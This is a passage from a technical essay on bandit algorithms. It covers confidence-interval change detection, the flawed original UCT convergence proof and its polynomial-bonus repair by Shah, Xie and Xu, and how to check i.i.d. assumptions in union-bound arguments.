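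Levy and colleagues use a much larger radius than this union bound requires. At n = 100, the radius is 0.99 and its failure probability is below 10⁻⁷⁵. This choice keeps the constants in the proof simple, but two intervals with equal sample counts always overlap until each is based on 391 observations.

A supermartingale could replace part of the union bound. One normal mixture for each arm and starting round would cover all later end points, so the error probability would be split among only KT starting points. With ρ = 2.2, this gives a radius of 0.340 at n = 100. Because the argument works round by round, it would also allow the environment to change an arm's mean in response to earlier play. The interval would then cover the average of the arm's means in the rounds when the algorithm pulled it.

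The block bound makes the test for changes reliable. On the good event, if an arm's mean has not changed, the confidence intervals from any two stretches of its data both contain that mean, so they overlap. Two disjoint intervals on this event therefore show that the mean has changed. The algorithm discards old data only after finding such intervals, and only for the class of arms in which the change occurred.

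Levy and colleagues assume that the learner knows which arms belong to which class. If class m has K_m arms and at most L_m changes, and M is the number of classes, the regret against the best arm in each round is, up to logarithms, of order

√(M · T · Σ (L_m + 1)K_m).

Suppose ten trending items change 99 times and 990 others never change. Earlier bounds used the total number of arms and changes, which gives 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. The new bound instead uses M · Σ (L_m + 1)K_m, which is 2 × (1,000 + 990) = 3,980. The bounds grow with the square root of these quantities, so the new one is about five times smaller, apart from constants and logarithms. Its explicit constant is 4,096, multiplied by ln²(2TK), so even for a single class of ten arms that never change, the bound is below T only after nearly 300 trillion rounds.

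### Tree search

In tree search, the rewards drift because the algorithm is learning. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT, which applies UCB1 to a tree of possible decisions. The root is the current position in a game or planning problem, and each branch is an action. A simulation follows one path down the tree and records the rewards along it. Each node on the path is a separate bandit problem whose arms are the available actions and whose reward is the total collected from that node onwards.

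Suppose the left action at the root leads to a node with two actions whose mean rewards are 0.9 and 0.1. The algorithm tries each once in its first two visits to the node, so the left action yields 0.5 on average over those visits. Later the algorithm mostly chooses the better action at that node, and the average approaches 0.9. A right action that always yields 0.6 therefore looks better at first.

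We can still write the left action's rewards on a tape. The lower node uses only its own visit counts, so if no other path leads to it, what it returns on its n-th visit does not depend on when the root sends a simulation there. The inclusion argument therefore works at the root. But the entries on the tape are neither independent nor identically distributed, so Hoeffding's inequality can fail even at a fixed n.

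Kocsis and Szepesvári argue by induction from the bottom of the tree. They assume that after s visits, the average reward of each action is within 2C√(ln t/s) of its limit, except with probability t⁻⁴ on each side, where C is a constant and t is the number of visits to the node above. They then state that if a node's actions have this property, the node's own average reward has it too. Their main theorem is that the bias of the root's estimate shrinks like ln n/n after n simulations. They omit most of the proofs for lack of space.

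Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the induction step is incorrect as stated. The proof, in a longer report from 2006, applies a lemma that requires conditional independence to a sequence that lacks it. They cite Szepesvári, one of UCT's two inventors, for the fact that the proof is incomplete.

The property itself is also too strong. Shah and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Audibert and colleagues that UCB's regret has only polynomial tails, even with independent rewards. To see why, suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. As long as the better action has given only zeros, UCB1 returns to it only when √(2 ln t/s) exceeds about 0.5, which allows about 8 ln n visits in n rounds. The probability that all of these visits give 0 is about 0.4^(8 ln n), or n^(−7.3).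 In that case, the node's average is near 0.5 when it should be near 0.6.

A logarithmic bonus one level up requires much thinner tails. After s = 10,000 visits to this node, the usual bonus √(2 ln t/s) is 0.1 when ln t = 50. The induction then requires a failure probability of at most e⁻²⁰⁰, but the actual probability is at least about e⁻⁶⁸. A larger constant in the bonus delays this violation but doesn't prevent it.

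Shah and colleagues instead assume a tail bound that can carry over from a node to its parent. For each action, they require constants β > 1, ξ > 0 and ½ ≤ η < 1 such that, for every n and every z ≥ 1, the sum of n rewards exceeds n times the action's limiting mean by at least n^η · z with probability at most β/z^ξ. The same bound must hold for the probability that the sum falls short by at least that amount. Independent bounded rewards satisfy this with η = ½ and any ξ.

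The bonus follows from the tail. For a failure probability of t^(−α), we set β/z^ξ equal to t^(−α), solve for z and divide the deviation by the number of visits s:

bonus = β^(1/ξ) · t^(α/ξ) / s^(1−η).

As with UCB1, the union bound over counts requires α > 2. Shah and colleagues prove that the node's own average then converges to the best action's mean and has a polynomial tail with exponent α − 1. Setting η = ½ and α = ξ/4 keeps η the same at every level and makes the bonus a constant times t^(1/4)/√s.

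Each level reduces the tail exponent from ξ to ξ/4 − 1. To keep α above 2 at the top, the exponents from the top down must exceed 8, 36, 148 and so on. The exponent at the bottom level can be as large as needed, but β grows with it. If β comes from Hoeffding's inequality for rewards in [0,1], a tree of depth 5 needs a constant of about 15 in the bottom bonus. That bonus exceeds the whole range of the rewards until the node has at least 48,000 visits. For depth 10, the node needs about 50 billion visits.

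The final theorem covers problems with finitely many actions, bounded rewards and deterministic moves, and the proof assumes a unique best action at every node. If the initial estimates at the bottom are off by at most ε₀, future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step and the tree has depth H, then the expected value estimate at the root is off by at most

γ^H · ε₀ + (constant)/√n.

The n^(−1/2) rate is slower than the (ln n)/n rate originally claimed because, with the polynomial bonus, the algorithm visits an inferior action on the order of √n times instead of ln n times. The theorem bounds the error of the expected estimate, not the probability of choosing the wrong move.

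Despite the gap in the proof, UCT performed well in Kocsis and Szepesvári's experiments on random game trees, finding the correct move after about as many evaluations as alpha-beta search, a standard exact method. Those experiments used a bonus that varied with depth, so they did not test the version in the theorem. Shah and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program built on tree search, also used a polynomial bonus, proportional to √t/s.

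Later papers build on the repaired argument. *POLY-HOOT* (2020) extends it to continuous spaces. Cömer and colleagues extended it in 2025 to moves with random outcomes, according to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which itself replaces the mean with a measure that accounts for risk.

Other algorithms avoid the drift. Shah and colleagues describe an earlier recursive method in which the bandit problem at each node is stationary. When the tree is known in advance, an algorithm can instead treat each complete path as an arm, as Kaufmann and Koolen do in their two-move game. The rewards of a path are then independent draws from one distribution, but a tree with eight actions per node and depth 8 has 16.8 million paths.

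### What is i.i.d., and indexed by what?

To check a proof of this kind, a reader can write down the list whose entries are supposed to be independent and identically distributed, and state what the index means. The reader can then check whether a different sequence of choices, by anyone, could change the distribution of the n-th entry.

Suppose a shop tests two prices while a competitor chooses among three. If customers behave alike throughout the year, "the n-th customer at our low price while the competitor charges its middle price" passes the test. "The n-th customer at our low price" fails because sales also depend on the competitor's price. If demand changes on known dates, each of the six price pairs needs a separate tape for each period. If the shop can't see the competitor's price, it can't tell which tape an observation belongs to. The martingale argument still bounds how far the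 sample mean is from the average of the means that applied, but that average may not predict sales at the competitor's next price.

The number of events in the union bound depends on which sets of entries the algorithm may average. If it always averages the first n, each tape of length T contributes T events. If it may average any consecutive block, each tape contributes T(T+1)/2. If it may discard individual rewards after seeing them, there are about 2^T possible sets, and Hoeffding's radius with a union bound over all of them never falls below 0.58.

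A tape may still be useful when no practical way of indexing its entries makes them i.i.d., as in UCT. The proof then needs a tail bound on the mean of the first n entries that holds for each fixed n without assuming the entries are i.i.d. After that, it can take a union bound over the possible values of n.
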